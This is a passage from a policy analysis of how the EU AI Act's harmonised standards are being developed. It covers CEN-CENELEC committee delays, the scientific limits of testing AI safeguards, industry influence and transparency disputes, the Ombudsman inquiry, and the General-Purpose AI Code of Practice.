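| Conformity assessment (prEN 18285) | Ballot by September 2025 | Public enquiry by February 2026 |
| Accuracy of computer vision (prEN 18281) | Working draft in September 2025 | Comments on the working draft until 17 December |

In December 2025 the committee also planned an enquiry on accuracy and robustness for 11 February 2026, as a second part of prEN 18229. The July data sheet uses that number for transparency and lists no part on accuracy and robustness.

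The data sheet has no target dates either. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC set a general target of the fourth quarter of 2026 for the delayed standards, and that quarter ends in less than four weeks. Outsiders have trouble finding anything more exact. The maker of a tool for tracking the drafts writes on the website of the AI Standards Hub, a British initiative that follows AI standards, that getting a clear picture used to require insider access to meetings or piecing together fragments of minutes.

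EN 18286 took 50 weeks to go from the start of its public enquiry to its citation. If other standards take about as long, a draft that entered enquiry today would gain legal effect in the second half of November 2027, about two weeks before the first high-risk rules apply. Drafts that have already been through enquiry could do so sooner.

For *European AI Standards*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 organisations that develop AI in Europe, including the model developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing. They concluded that providers needed at least 12 months to put the standards into practice but would get about six under the original timetable. Kilian sits on the board of the German AI Association, whose members gain from later deadlines, so the 12-month figure may be somewhat high. If it is right, providers of hiring software will have too little time to apply any standard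 that the Commission cites from now on, even with the extra 16 months.

### Consensus, comments and the February 2025 review

In standards work, consensus means general agreement without sustained opposition on important points, so drafters have to deal with every serious objection. In December 2025, eight months after the first deadline, the group on risk management was still working through more than 400 requests to reconsider points in its draft. About 200 people from 22 European countries had registered for the committee's meeting in Copenhagen the month before, where the committee first received a calendar with strict time limits for resolving comments.

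Huw Roberts and Marta Ziosi, two researchers at Oxford, heard about the same problem in the international standards bodies when they interviewed 50 experts on AI standards for *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (2025). Some of the experts said that efforts to include more people had slowed the work, because newcomers who could not attend regularly would reopen questions the group had nearly agreed on. One estimated that a new participant needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process, which is most of the time the Commission first allowed for developing the AI Act's standards.

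The committee also had less to build on than usual. European committees often adopt or adapt international standards, but the Commission had ruled out ISO/IEC 42001 for quality management. According to ETUC's September 2024 newsletter, JTC 21 also declined to develop two other key standards jointly with the international bodies ISO and IEC. This gave the Europeans control over the text but left them more of it to write. Kilian and colleagues counted about 35 standardisation activities in progress in early 2025. At the Copenhagen meeting, the Commission attributed the delays largely to a shortage of technical expertise. CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* records that the Commission also pressed there for the "long-overdue standards".

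Quality was another problem. When the European Commission reviewed the drafts in February 2025, two months before the first deadline, it found problems with their level of technical detail, their structure and scope, and how they fitted together. They need to fit together because no single standard covers a whole product. A company that sells hiring software might need the risk management standard to identify unfair rankings as a hazard, the bias standard to measure the unfairness, and the human oversight standard to let recruiters correct it. If each drafting group assumes that another has dealt with a point, the company can follow every standard and still break the law. At the end of 2025, a forum within the committee was still looking for such gaps, and for overlaps.

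Drafts with problems of this kind have to be rewritten. In June 2025 the cybersecurity group expected to start its public enquiry in July. By December the Commission had examined the working draft and listed the improvements needed before the standard could support a presumption of conformity, and the group was redrafting the whole document. The Commission argues that its early checks catch flaws that would otherwise lead it to reject finished standards, which it says was common when it relied on outside consultants. It has since decided to assess every requested AI standard before public enquiry. That seems sensible, though making the decision in 2023 would have saved more time.

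### Why the subject resists standardisation

Scientific difficulties also delayed the standards, and more staff and shorter meetings would not have removed them. Bisconti and Galisai write that a standard requires a method that independent parties can apply with consistent results, and that many AI methods are stochastic, meaning that chance affects their output. Engineers can suppress the variation by fixing the random seed (the number from which a program derives its random choices), the hardware and the software versions. But then they are testing something different from the live service, which runs on many machines under changing loads and receives frequent updates.

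Suppose a standard requires a laboratory to test a misuse filter on 100 attacks drawn at random from a large, fixed collection, and the filter passes if it stops at least 96. A filter that stops 97% of the whole collection is good enough, but it would fail this test about 18% of the time by chance. With 1,000 attacks and the same 96% pass mark, it would fail about 3% of the time. Bisconti and Galisai want standards to require confidence intervals and a report of how much results vary between runs, which would help with this problem.

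Neither remedy helps if the collection of attacks poorly predicts what real attackers will do. Bisconti and Galisai call evaluation practices immature. Benchmarks often reward a model for matching surface patterns, and small changes in the test data can cause large drops in performance. Harmful behaviour can also emerge from a combination of prompts and software tools that no one thought to test. They conclude that one score is too fragile and that testers need families of tests, including attacks by people trying to break the system. A standard would have to describe these tests precisely enough for two laboratories to get similar results, but loosely enough to cover future threats. Once a system is updated, results from a test at launch soon apply to an old version, and repeating every test after each update could cost too much.

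Some of the concepts are also disputed. Roberts and Ziosi studied fairness in large language models because it is a fairly mature topic in AI governance, and even there they found little agreement. Suppose the hiring software shortlists 50% of male applicants and 41% of female applicants. Under the four-fifths rule used in the United States, a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's may indicate discrimination. The women's rate is 82% of the men's, so the software passes. One interviewee said that deploying a system built to that rule would be illegal in the United Kingdom. A committee can write either country's rule into a standard, but it has no technical grounds for choosing between them. Language models are a further difficulty because they produce text, while many existing bias standards assume a system that sorts people or things into categories.

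The order in which JTC 21's standards have advanced suggests that these scientific difficulties contributed to the delay. The standard on quality management, with which other industries have decades of experience, was finished first. In December 2025 the groups on bias and datasets were still preparing working drafts, although they work in the same committee under the same rules. But the risk management standard is late too, even though it is also largely about procedure, so scientific difficulty cannot explain all of the delay. The datasets group was also short of contributors.

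### When a subject is ready

Bisconti and Galisai think Europe can and should write AI standards now, if it chooses their contents carefully. General standards can already require providers, throughout a product's life, to analyse hazards, link each hazard to a control, test the control, and keep logs from which investigators can reconstruct an incident. They would leave numerical limits to later standards for particular sectors. Where nobody knows the right limit, a standard can require a staged release, in which the provider gradually gives more users access while watching for early signs of harm. They consider a topic ready for a standard when there are activities and evidence that an assessor can check, even if no one can yet state how good the result must be.

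Roberts and Ziosi want standards bodies to deal with "trailing-edge" issues, where practice is well established, and to leave "leading-edge" ones, such as new methods for testing models, to more agile organisations. Such organisations include government AI safety institutes and industry groups such as MLCommons, which writes benchmarks. A standard might require a developer to test its model for dangerous capabilities, and one of these organisations would supply and update the test.

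Roberts and Ziosi considered two other solutions. New organisations could replace the standards bodies, as the Internet Engineering Task Force did for the internet. But internet companies needed common technical rules for their networks to connect at all. Companies have less reason to agree on strict rules about harm to other people unless a government or a customer pushes them, and the established bodies already work with governments. The standards bodies could also use their existing fast tracks. Roberts and Ziosi doubt this would be enough, because an ISO standard normally takes 18 to 36 months and even a fast track is slow compared with AI development. Fast-tracked standards also receive less scrutiny, which makes it easier for companies to capture the process.

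Their evidence covers one topic and mainly the international bodies, and they say the case is not meant to represent every area. Still, Roberts and Ziosi agree with Bisconti and Galisai that general procedures are ready. They disagree about who should write the detailed tests, which matters for the invented developer of the earlier sections because testing biological-weapons filters is a leading-edge subject. Bisconti and Galisai's approach would put the test in a specialised standard, which would have to pass through all the committee stages. Roberts and Ziosi's would let a safety institute revise the test every few months, but it would give no presumption of conformity. Under the present rules, a developer is unlikely to get a test that is both current and legally powerful.

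### The shortcuts of October 2025

CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up the work within their own system. At a meeting on 14 to 16 October 2025, their technical boards told JTC 21 to form a small drafting group of experts already active in the committee to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The regular working groups would then see each text "for information and final comments" before public enquiry. If the national bodies approved a draft at enquiry, CEN and CENELEC would skip the formal vote that normally follows.

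CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* defends the package as exceptional and temporary. The enquiry remains open to everyone, and the boards consulted the EU-funded groups that represent consumers, workers and small businesses. According to CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025), several members of the technical committee warned that a smaller drafting group and compressed steps would weaken the core principle of consensus and could have serious unintended consequences. The affected drafts included those on trustworthiness, datasets and bias, on which agreement was hardest to reach.

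The objectors have a strong point, and not only because the drafting group is small. When CEN and CENELEC skip the vote, comments from the enquiry have to wait for the next version of the standard, and work on that version begins after the current one is published. Suppose a disability group shows during the enquiry that a required bias test overlooks applicants who use screen readers. If the national bodies approve the draft anyway, the flaw stays in the published text. If the Commission then cited that text, companies would have a presumption of conformity based on a test known to be flawed until the revision arrived. The Commission could refuse to cite it, but then skipping the vote would have saved no time.

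The shortcuts had not worked by July 2026. Nine months after the boards' decision, the drafts on bias, datasets and trustworthiness were all still listed as unfinished. Supporters could argue that an imperfect standard is better than none, and that companies would otherwise each invent their own bias test, perhaps with worse faults, but the delay makes that argument less persuasive.

### Forty-one months of AI progress

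AI developers greatly improved their agents in roughly the time it took one standard on paperwork, EN 18286, to go from public draft to citation. CEN and CENELEC opened the public enquiry on the standard in October 2025. In the same month, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real paid freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent succeeded in 2.5% of cases. In November 2026, a few weeks after the standard gained legal effect, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2.

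The index measures what agents can do and provides little information about safeguards. Some standards would remain useful despite this kind of progress. A requirement to track versions or name the person who approves a release is as useful for a strong model as for a weak one. A collection of attacks on a weapons filter would become outdated much faster, because attackers can use better models to look for new attacks. The pass mark would become outdated too. Letting through two requests in a hundred may be tolerable if the model's answers add little to what is in a textbook, but not once a single answer can take someone past a step that used to stop them. A committee could update the number, but it would need to do so more often than every four years, the average that the Commission hopes to reach.

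### What can fill the gap

The easiest substitute is guidance, which the Commission can write without waiting for a standards body. The Commission told the European Ombudsman in a February 2026 reply that it could issue guidance to cover what the late standards leave open. The Omnibus requires guidelines on combining the Act with existing product laws by 1 August 2027, and guidance on monitoring products after sale, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. Guidance explains how the Commission interprets the law, but following it creates no presumption of conformity.

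Common specifications would create a presumption of conformity. Article 41 sets two conditions for adopting them. First, the standards bodies must have refused a request for a standard, missed the deadline or delivered a deficient standard. Second, the Official Journal must not have cited a harmonised standard on the same requirements, and must not be expected to cite one within a reasonable period. A company that departs from a common specification has to show that its own solution is at least equivalent.

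The missed deadline of August 2025 satisfied the first condition. Whether the second is met is debatable as long as CEN and CENELEC keep promising the standards soon. The Commission nevertheless told the Ombudsman that it had no plans for common specifications. It said that it valued the standards process for reflecting the state of the art and a consensus of industry and society. It would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate, but it did not say how much more delay would lead it to do so.

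There may also be a practical reason. Common specifications would remove the institutional causes of delay, because the Commission would not need a consensus of national bodies, but the scientific causes would remain. Commission officials would need a reproducible test for bias or robustness just as the committee does, and the Commission had assigned only about a dozen people to review drafts written by others. In October 2026 the Commission proposed broader changes to the rules on standardisation. They would clarify when it may use common specifications, allow wider use of technical specifications from outside the official system, let interim results support conformity, and open urgent or highly specialised work to other organisations. The proposal comes close to what Roberts and Ziosi recommend, but the European Parliament and the Council have not yet approved it.

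Legislators can also write the test of adequacy into the law. The Omnibus did this for a new ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban covers systems made for that purpose. It also covers any system from which users can foreseeably and repeatedly obtain such material, if the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Under Recital 12, adequate safeguards must match the state of the art and must demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood in the specific case. They must also account for foreseeable misuse, including ways around them that need no significant technical modification of the system. If people get around them, the provider must take reasonable corrective measures.

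The Omnibus took less than eight months from proposal to adoption, and the ban has applied since 2 December 2026. No AI Act standard has progressed nearly as fast. The test also covers matters that EN 18286 leaves to the provider, because it is based on the safeguard's effect and describes the attacker the safeguard should withstand.

The wording still contains no number. If legislators applied it to weapons filters, the invented developer would argue that blocking 98 attempts out of 100 matches its best rivals and reduces the risk sufficiently. A regulator could answer that two successful attempts are too many for a weapon that could kill thousands. The wording raises the right issues, but an authority or a court would have to settle them case by case, probably after release. "State of the art" also depends on what the industry has achieved. If every developer's filter is poor, a poor filter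 meets that part of the test, and only the requirement of sufficient reduction could rule it out.

### Does slowness buy quality and legitimacy?

Defenders of the process say the time is well spent because slow drafting lets more people find mistakes. They also say a text that industry, unions and consumer groups have all worked on deserves more trust than one a few officials wrote in a hurry. The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, shares this view of participation. Its *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market* calls inclusiveness essential for a legitimate and effective system.

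On quality, the record partly supports this argument. The Commission was right to stop a cybersecurity draft that could not support a presumption of conformity, and a rushed citation would have been worse than a late one. But the February 2025 review came 21 months after the request and still found basic faults in structure and scope. Time alone had not produced sound drafts. Someone had to check the texts against the law and object, and the Commission could have organised such a review much earlier.

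The claim about legitimacy is weaker, because a long process lets more people take part only if they can afford to stay. The Commission told the Ombudsman that the length of the process and the resulting cost are among the main difficulties for the groups representing consumers, workers, small firms and the environment. A large company can afford each extra year of meetings more easily than these groups can.

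The public also cannot see how the committee reached its compromises. In a letter to the Commission of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, acknowledged the efforts to make the process inclusive but considered the lack of public access to agendas, minutes and the list of participants an important unresolved issue. She was still pressing the Commission for more openness on 27 November, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). By then the drafters had been at work for three and a half years, and EN 18286 had been giving companies a presumption of conformity for six weeks.

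## Who writes the AI Act's standards

Experts on JTC 21, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, wrote EN 18286 and are now writing the other standards for the AI Act. The public cannot look up their names or employers. Many work for companies that will have to follow the standards, but estimates of the number differ.

### How someone joins the committee

A company that wants to join JTC 21 must go through a national standards body, such as DIN in Germany or AFNOR in France. It pays the body a membership fee and joins its AI committee, known as a mirror committee. It can then ask to send someone to JTC 21 as one of the country's experts. Camille Dornier, who followed the work for the consumer organisation BEUC, explained in *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, that a company with branches in several countries can do this in each of them.

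JTC 21 drafts its standards in five working groups, where experts speak for themselves and their employers. National delegations make the strategic decisions and vote, following positions agreed in their mirror committees. An expert can therefore win an argument about a clause without their national body's support, but the national bodies must approve the finished text.

The fee is a minor expense for a multinational. Experts usually pay for their own travel and hotels too, and the work takes a lot of time. Natalia Giorgi of the trade union confederation ETUC told Corporate Europe Observatory that attending meetings and compiling her organisation's comments was a full-time job. A participant from another non-profit said it took nine months just to get access to the documents.

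The EU subsidises four organisations that represent interests other than big business. According to the European Commission, in an average year the consumer group ANEC receives €1.37 million, the environmental coalition ECOS €833,000, the trade union confederation ETUC €366,000 and Small Business Standards €1.65 million. These sums cover their work on standards in every industry. The four can take part in discussions but cannot vote.

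They still have some influence. Small Business Standards leads the working group on quality management, risk management and conformity assessment, so a representative of small firms led the group that drafted EN 18286. ANEC has experts in every working group, ETUC chairs a task group on inclusiveness, and ECOS mostly observes.

Seven Commission officials are registered as non-voting observers. Five come from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act's implementation, and that unit also supplies expertise for the Commission's assessment of finished standards. The assessors will know the texts well, but they may find it awkward to reject a draft that their colleagues have been advising on for years. CEN and CENELEC must report to the Commission every six months, including on what they have done to get affected groups represented.

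### What the confidentiality rules hide

JTC 21 keeps its minutes and list of members on an online platform that only participants and a few Commission officials can open. Under CEN and CENELEC's rules, working documents should not leave the organisations involved in the work. Every meeting begins with the code of conduct, which restricts what experts may reveal about one another. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes it as a promise to reveal neither the identity nor the affiliation of other participants, but the full sentence applies only when an expert uses information that is missing from the official minutes, and the other person can consent to being named. Many policy meetings have a similar rule. Some experts evidently read JTC 21's more broadly, since one told Corporate Europe Observatory that they could not even discuss who was on the committee.

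Even the members' list would not show an outsider who employs each expert. It shows which national body appointed them, so someone who works for an American company but was appointed by the Irish body appears as an Irish expert. Consultants do not have to declare publicly which clients they represent.

The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) defends the secrecy on grounds of copyright and personal data protection, and notes that anyone may register with a national body and ask to take part. Copyright could explain why the minutes are closed, but neither reason explains why the public cannot see a table of how many experts work for software companies, consultancies, universities and unions. Such a table would identify nobody and contain nothing that CEN or CENELEC sells. A few national bodies already publish who sits on their AI committees.

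### Two counts of one committee

Without such a table, Corporate Europe Observatory made its own count, and JTC 21's inclusiveness task group later sent the experts a questionnaire.

| | Corporate Europe Observatory's count | The questionnaire cited by the European Commission |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Date | Published in January 2025 | Launched on 14 March 2025 |
| Method | Searches of LinkedIn and other public profiles for people who said, or whose colleagues said, that they took part | Experts reported the interests they represented |
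| People covered | 143, when the committee had more than 200 registered experts | Number of replies not public |
| Result | 55% from companies or consultancies, 16% from academia and think tanks, 9% from civil society | Civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together make up more than half |

Corporate Europe Observatory admits that its list is incomplete but sees no reason to think that self-reporting favours one group over another. That is debatable, because a consultant can win clients by advertising a seat on the committee, whereas a civil servant has little to gain. The missing people could also change the totals. If there were exactly 200 registered experts, including all 143 on the list, 78 of whom come from companies and consultancies, then people from those groups would make up 39% of the committee if none of the other 57 belonged to them and 68% if all of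 them did.

The questionnaire is harder to assess because its results are on the closed platform. When the Commission cited them to the Ombudsman, it did not give a response rate or a breakdown by group. It also said it had no official statistics on the membership. In January 2025, it had told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry still made up the majority.

Both counts could be accurate. Corporate Europe Observatory grouped 24 consultants with industry. If consultants like these called themselves "independents" in the questionnaire, classifying the 24 the same way would lower the corporate share of the Observatory's sample to 38% and leave everyone else with 62%. Whether a consultant is independent depends on who pays for their time, which neither count shows.

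The totals are also weak evidence that the large American technology companies, which worry Corporate Europe Observatory most, dominate the committee. More than half of the corporate representatives it found worked for European companies, and nearly a quarter, about 13 people, worked for American ones. It found roughly as many people from civil society. Microsoft and IBM had four current employees each on the list. If the large American companies do dominate, it must be by being more active than other members. That is quite possible, since an officer of one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people keep track of the work and at most five write the standards.

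The national committees provide firmer evidence, since some of them publish their member lists and their countries have votes. By Corporate Europe Observatory's count, industry makes up more than half of the French committee and civil society makes up 4%. In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 listed members come from industry. The United Kingdom's standards body still takes part after Brexit, and only two of its committee's 89 members come from civil society.

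### How a company could shape a standard

Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees describe several ways a large company can get more than its share of influence. One expert had seen people from seven countries express very similar opinions, in what looked like a consensus, and then realised they all had the same line manager. Others said companies pay consultants to join the national bodies of countries where the companies have no office. Microsoft employees regularly lead at least three national delegations. The head of a delegation has to present the position the national committee agreed, but can choose how firmly to defend it and when to ask an awkward question.

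The 2022 reform reserved the key votes for delegates of national bodies. *In Support of Market-Driven Standards*, a paper by the Brussels think tank ECIPE, objects that the reform assumes multinationals from outside the EU have undue influence. If Corporate Europe Observatory is right, the reform also fails to curb that influence, because the same multinationals can speak through the national bodies.

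Companies can also influence a standard through its first draft. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, explained that a group often starts with an empty page and an open call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy on, say, testing for bias can submit it, and will have less to change if the standard stays close to that policy.

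International standards can have the same effect. More than a third of the standards that JTC 21 was developing in late 2024 were highly similar to texts from ISO and IEC. Corporate Europe Observatory found a named editor for seven of those international texts, and six of the editors worked for companies. European civil society groups often have no seat at ISO or IEC, so they first see the wording after others have settled it.

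The cost of taking part increases all of these advantages. Gornet (2025) interviewed JTC 21 experts for a doctoral thesis, *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, and found that experts from large companies tend to work in teams, while academics and civil society experts struggled to find the time and money to take part and were often frustrated. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act* adds that the Act's formal consultation of other groups is non-binding, which leaves large corporations free to dominate.

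Some of the accusations are weaker. Microsoft hosted a meeting of the whole committee at its Dublin office in February 2024, and Amazon sponsored one in Turin that November. The Commission answered that the hosting national body chooses the venue, and that the meeting after Dublin was at a university in Bath. This support may create some goodwill, but nobody has linked it to a change in any text.

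The Commission's main defence is that writing standards requires people from industry. Someone who has never built a hiring system may well write a test that nobody can run. Corporate Europe Observatory wants JTC 21 to adopt transparency and balance rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that such a declaration would exclude every company that sells AI systems. The need for expertise is a good reason to let industry experts take part and to reject that rule, but it does not justify hiding whom they work for. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

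### What would count as capture

Companies capture a standard when they shape it to serve themselves at the expense of the people it should protect. Holding many committee seats is not enough to show this. Suppose an early draft of the bias standard said that a provider "shall" test its hiring software on applicants with disabilities. A software company asks for "should" without giving a technical reason, and the committee accepts the change over a disability group's objections. If the weaker wording remained in the published standard, that would be strong evidence of capture. To find such a case, a researcher would need successive drafts, the comments on them with each commenter's employer, and the reasons for each decision. The committee's rules keep most of this from the public.

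The best-documented dispute concerns ISO/IEC 42001, the international management standard that the Commission later ruled out for Article 17. An expert active in both the European and international committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that large American companies had made a "big push" to use it. A Microsoft employee had edited the international text and also served as JTC 21's editor on the subject. The expert said the international standard's definition of risk would have let companies weigh people's rights against profit. JTC 21 finally agreed to go through the text line by line and depart from it where necessary. The draft of EN 18286 does not use the ISO/IEC definition of risk.

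On this account, the companies tried to shape the standard and largely failed, but the dispute delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year. Only one unnamed person described the push, although Sebastian Hallensleben, then chair of JTC 21, and the Commission both said on the record that the international standard was a poor fit. Some interviewees suspected that large companies were deliberately causing delays to keep the work at the international level. Some companies gained when the EU postponed the high-risk rules, but that does not show that anyone planned the delay, and companies that wanted a presumption of conformity lost by it.

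The public draft of EN 18286 contains wording that a reluctant company would like, such as optional clauses on consulting affected people and letting employees raise concerns. But Gornet's research suggests a more innocent explanation. Gornet argues that standards bodies keep their texts general to avoid hard choices about values. The JTC 21 experts are technical specialists who found the Act's emphasis on ethics and fundamental rights confusing, and they were under pressure to deliver quickly. A committee with no corporate members might have written the same clauses. Gornet does conclude that multinationals are over-represented and hold significant influence. The evidence for unequal influence is good, but no public draft shows that it led to capture.

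Even a perfectly balanced committee would have a legitimacy problem. Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, consider Article 10 of the Act, which calls for data practices appropriate to a system's purpose and leaves the details to the standards bodies. Someone then has to decide how much bias is tolerable. Davis and Schmidt describe a dilemma that other commentators have raised. The experts can decide such questions themselves, arguably without a mandate, or seek agreement between groups with opposing interests, which may be impossible. The documents on bias that JTC 21 had already approved avoid the question. Setting pass marks for a misuse filter would raise the same difficulty.

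### The rulings that made standards part of EU law

This concern carries legal weight because of a dispute about crushed rock. James Elliott Construction built a youth centre in Dublin with rock supplied by Irish Asphalt. Pyrite in the rock made it swell, and the building cracked. The companies disagreed over whether the rock met the Irish standard implementing a European harmonised standard, and the Irish Supreme Court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether it could interpret a harmonised standard.

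In *James Elliott Construction* (C-613/14), decided on 27 October 2016, the Court of Justice held that it could interpret a harmonised standard, which it treated as part of EU law. A private body had written the standard, but the Commission had requested it, monitored the work and published its reference, which gave the standard legal effects. The Court said the Commission's role included "detailed monitoring" and checking the final draft before publication.

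The Commission says that it then tightened its procedures by issuing new guidance for officials who check standards, revising the template for its requests, and publishing citations in the part of the Official Journal reserved for legislation. DIGITALEUROPE, a technology industry lobby, complains in *A European standardisation system fit for global influence* (2025) that these changes have caused long delays and uncertainty. Stricter checks take time, but without them the Commission would be giving legal force to a private text it had barely examined.

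In the second case, two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org in California and Right to Know in Ireland, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, most of them on toy safety. The Commission refused, to protect the commercial interests of the standards bodies that sell them. The Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosure on 5 March 2024 (*Public.Resource.Org*, C-588/21 P), because people must be able to read the law that applies to them.

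The Commission accepts that it must disclose standards that form part of EU law, but only once the Official Journal has cited them. EN 18286 now meets that condition, so an applicant rejected by hiring software should be able to get the text from the Commission without buying it. The applicant could not find out who had asked for consultation to be optional. The Commission argues that drafts, comments and minutes have no legal effect and fall outside the ruling, and that publishing them would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially. The Court has not decided that point.

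This distinction fits the Court's reasoning about legal effects, but it means the public gets the text only when it is too late to change it. The Commission points out that anyone may comment during the public enquiry. By then, however, the experts have been arguing for months or years, and outsiders who cannot see which alternatives the experts rejected have to guess why a clause reads as it does.

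### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory used both rulings in its complaint of 16 July 2025 to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. It asked for the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients and the committee's working documents to be made public, and for a better balance of interests.

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. Her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, describes the drafters' task as including technical matters and "broader discretionary choices" about safety and fundamental rights. The Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory that it was not responsible for what CEN and CENELEC produce or how they produce it. Anjinho found this hard to reconcile with the case law. She sent the Commission 13 questions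 and asked to inspect documents, including a list of the experts and their employers.

In its reply of 12 February 2026, the Commission said this quotation was incomplete because it had also mentioned its power to endorse or reject finished standards. It said it now fully recognised its duty to monitor the work in detail. It conceded little on members' affiliations. It said it had held no documents on the committee's membership when Corporate Europe Observatory requested them, although it had written in January 2025 that it had access to the list of registered members. Both statements may be true, since the list is on CEN and CENELEC's platform, but that does not help anyone find out who is writing the rules.

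On 30 April 2026 the European Ombudsman accepted that the reply had clarified how the Commission monitors the work. She then asked to meet Commission staff by mid-June to find out whether the Commission had any legal means of requiring the standards bodies to be more open.

Anjinho adopted her decision on 25 November 2026 and announced it two days later. The European Ombudsman's official summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), reports that she found no maladministration. She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to involve civil society more. She still stressed the importance of transparency, encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the bodies more open, and suggested ways to do so.

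The decision largely clears the Commission of neglecting its supervision. It does not settle whether companies have captured the standards, because the inquiry examined the Commission's conduct, not how particular clauses were written. The Commission can also ignore the suggestions, since an Ombudsman cannot give orders to an EU institution. The Commission's proposal of October 2026 would replace Regulation 1025/2012, a step that Adach (2026) welcomed in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* on behalf of the think tank OpenForum Europe. The European Parliament and the Council could go further than the Ombudsman by using the new law to make the standards bodies publish their experts' employers.

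### Moving political questions to the Commission

Karen Yeung, a professor at the University of Birmingham, and Patricia Shaw, who runs the consultancy Beyond Reach, think that openness alone would not be enough. In 2025, when it was already clear that CEN and CENELEC would miss their August deadline, they proposed a "twin track", as the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* reports. Standards bodies would still write the standards that mainly make products work together or provide minimum levels of health and safety. The Commission would oversee the rest as common specifications, after an open public debate. This second track would cover cases where a provider's interests conflict directly with other people's, or where the need to protect those people is politically disputed.

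The proposal gives the contested choices to a public institution that answers to the European Parliament. This division works well for bias in hiring software, because employers, software companies and applicants want different things and measurement can't settle whose interest should prevail. A filter against biological weapons is harder to assign. It protects health and safety, which is a reason to give it to the standards bodies, but the public and the developer have different interests in where its pass mark is set, which is a reason to give it to the Commission. Yeung and Shaw acknowledge that someone still has to work out concrete criteria for choosing a track.

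Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) takes the opposite view. Its *Common Specifications* (2025) argues that harmonised standards should remain the main route because they promote innovation, legal certainty and competitiveness, and that the Commission should use common specifications only in well-defined, exceptional cases. Both sides want the process for common specifications to be transparent and inclusive.

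Companies would still have influence if the Commission drafted the standards. Officials would need their technical knowledge, and a well-staffed company can answer a public consultation more thoroughly than a small charity. But the Commission's documents, unlike those of CEN and CENELEC, are subject to EU rules on public access, so outsiders would have a better chance of tracing who asked for what. Corporate Europe Observatory is also sceptical of Commission-led drafting. The Commission's AI Office organised the drafting of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models without a standards body, and Corporate Europe Observatory considered that process at least as friendly to industry as the work of JTC 21.

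## The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models

The Code of Practice is the only EU yardstick written for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last applies only to models with systemic risk and directly addresses whether a dangerous model's safeguards are adequate. A developer that follows the Code gains no presumption of conformity. The developer also writes most of the criteria by which it judges its own model, though the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, can challenge them.

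### A code until there is a standard

Article 55 of the AI Act requires the providers of these models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate their systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. It does not state how much risk may remain. Articles 53(4) and 55(2) give a provider these ways to show that it complies:

- It can rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard exists.
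- It can follow a harmonised standard, which brings a presumption of conformity.
- If it does neither, it must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses.

Providers of general-purpose AI models cannot use a standard yet, because the Commission had not requested one for these models by October 2026. The European Parliament's research service notes that the Commission presents the Code as a practical tool comparable to a harmonised standard. But the Code would protect a provider less than a harmonised standard would in a dispute. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), who drafted the safety and security chapter, state in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". The Commission could therefore find that a provider had broken the Act despite following every measure in the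 Code, without first having to rebut a presumption of conformity.

The Digital Omnibus seems to have left this arrangement unchanged. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) points out that the Omnibus did not affect the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models, which began on 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. The European Parliament's note, updated in October 2026 after the Omnibus entered into force, still ties the presumption of conformity to harmonised standards.

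A provider can rely on a code only once the authorities have found it adequate. The Commission did so in an opinion of 1 August 2025, and the AI Board, which represents the member states, agreed. According to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission concluded that the Code "adequately covers" the duties in Articles 53 and 55. It noted that the Code had no formal key performance indicators, but considered the reporting commitments adequate for now. The Code could omit indicators because Article 56 calls for them only "as appropriate", but without them the Commission has no agreed number to hold a provider to, such as the share of weapons requests that a filter must block.

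The 2024 text of Article 56(6), reproduced in MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*, also lets the Commission approve a code by implementing act and "give it a general validity within the Union". The effect of such approval is unclear. The Act attaches no presumption of conformity to general validity, so an approved Code would probably remain one way of demonstrating compliance. On one reading, it would become the only way, which would make a voluntary code close to binding because companies that had refused to sign could no longer propose their own measures. So far the Commission has relied only on its finding that the Code is adequate.

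### What a signature gains

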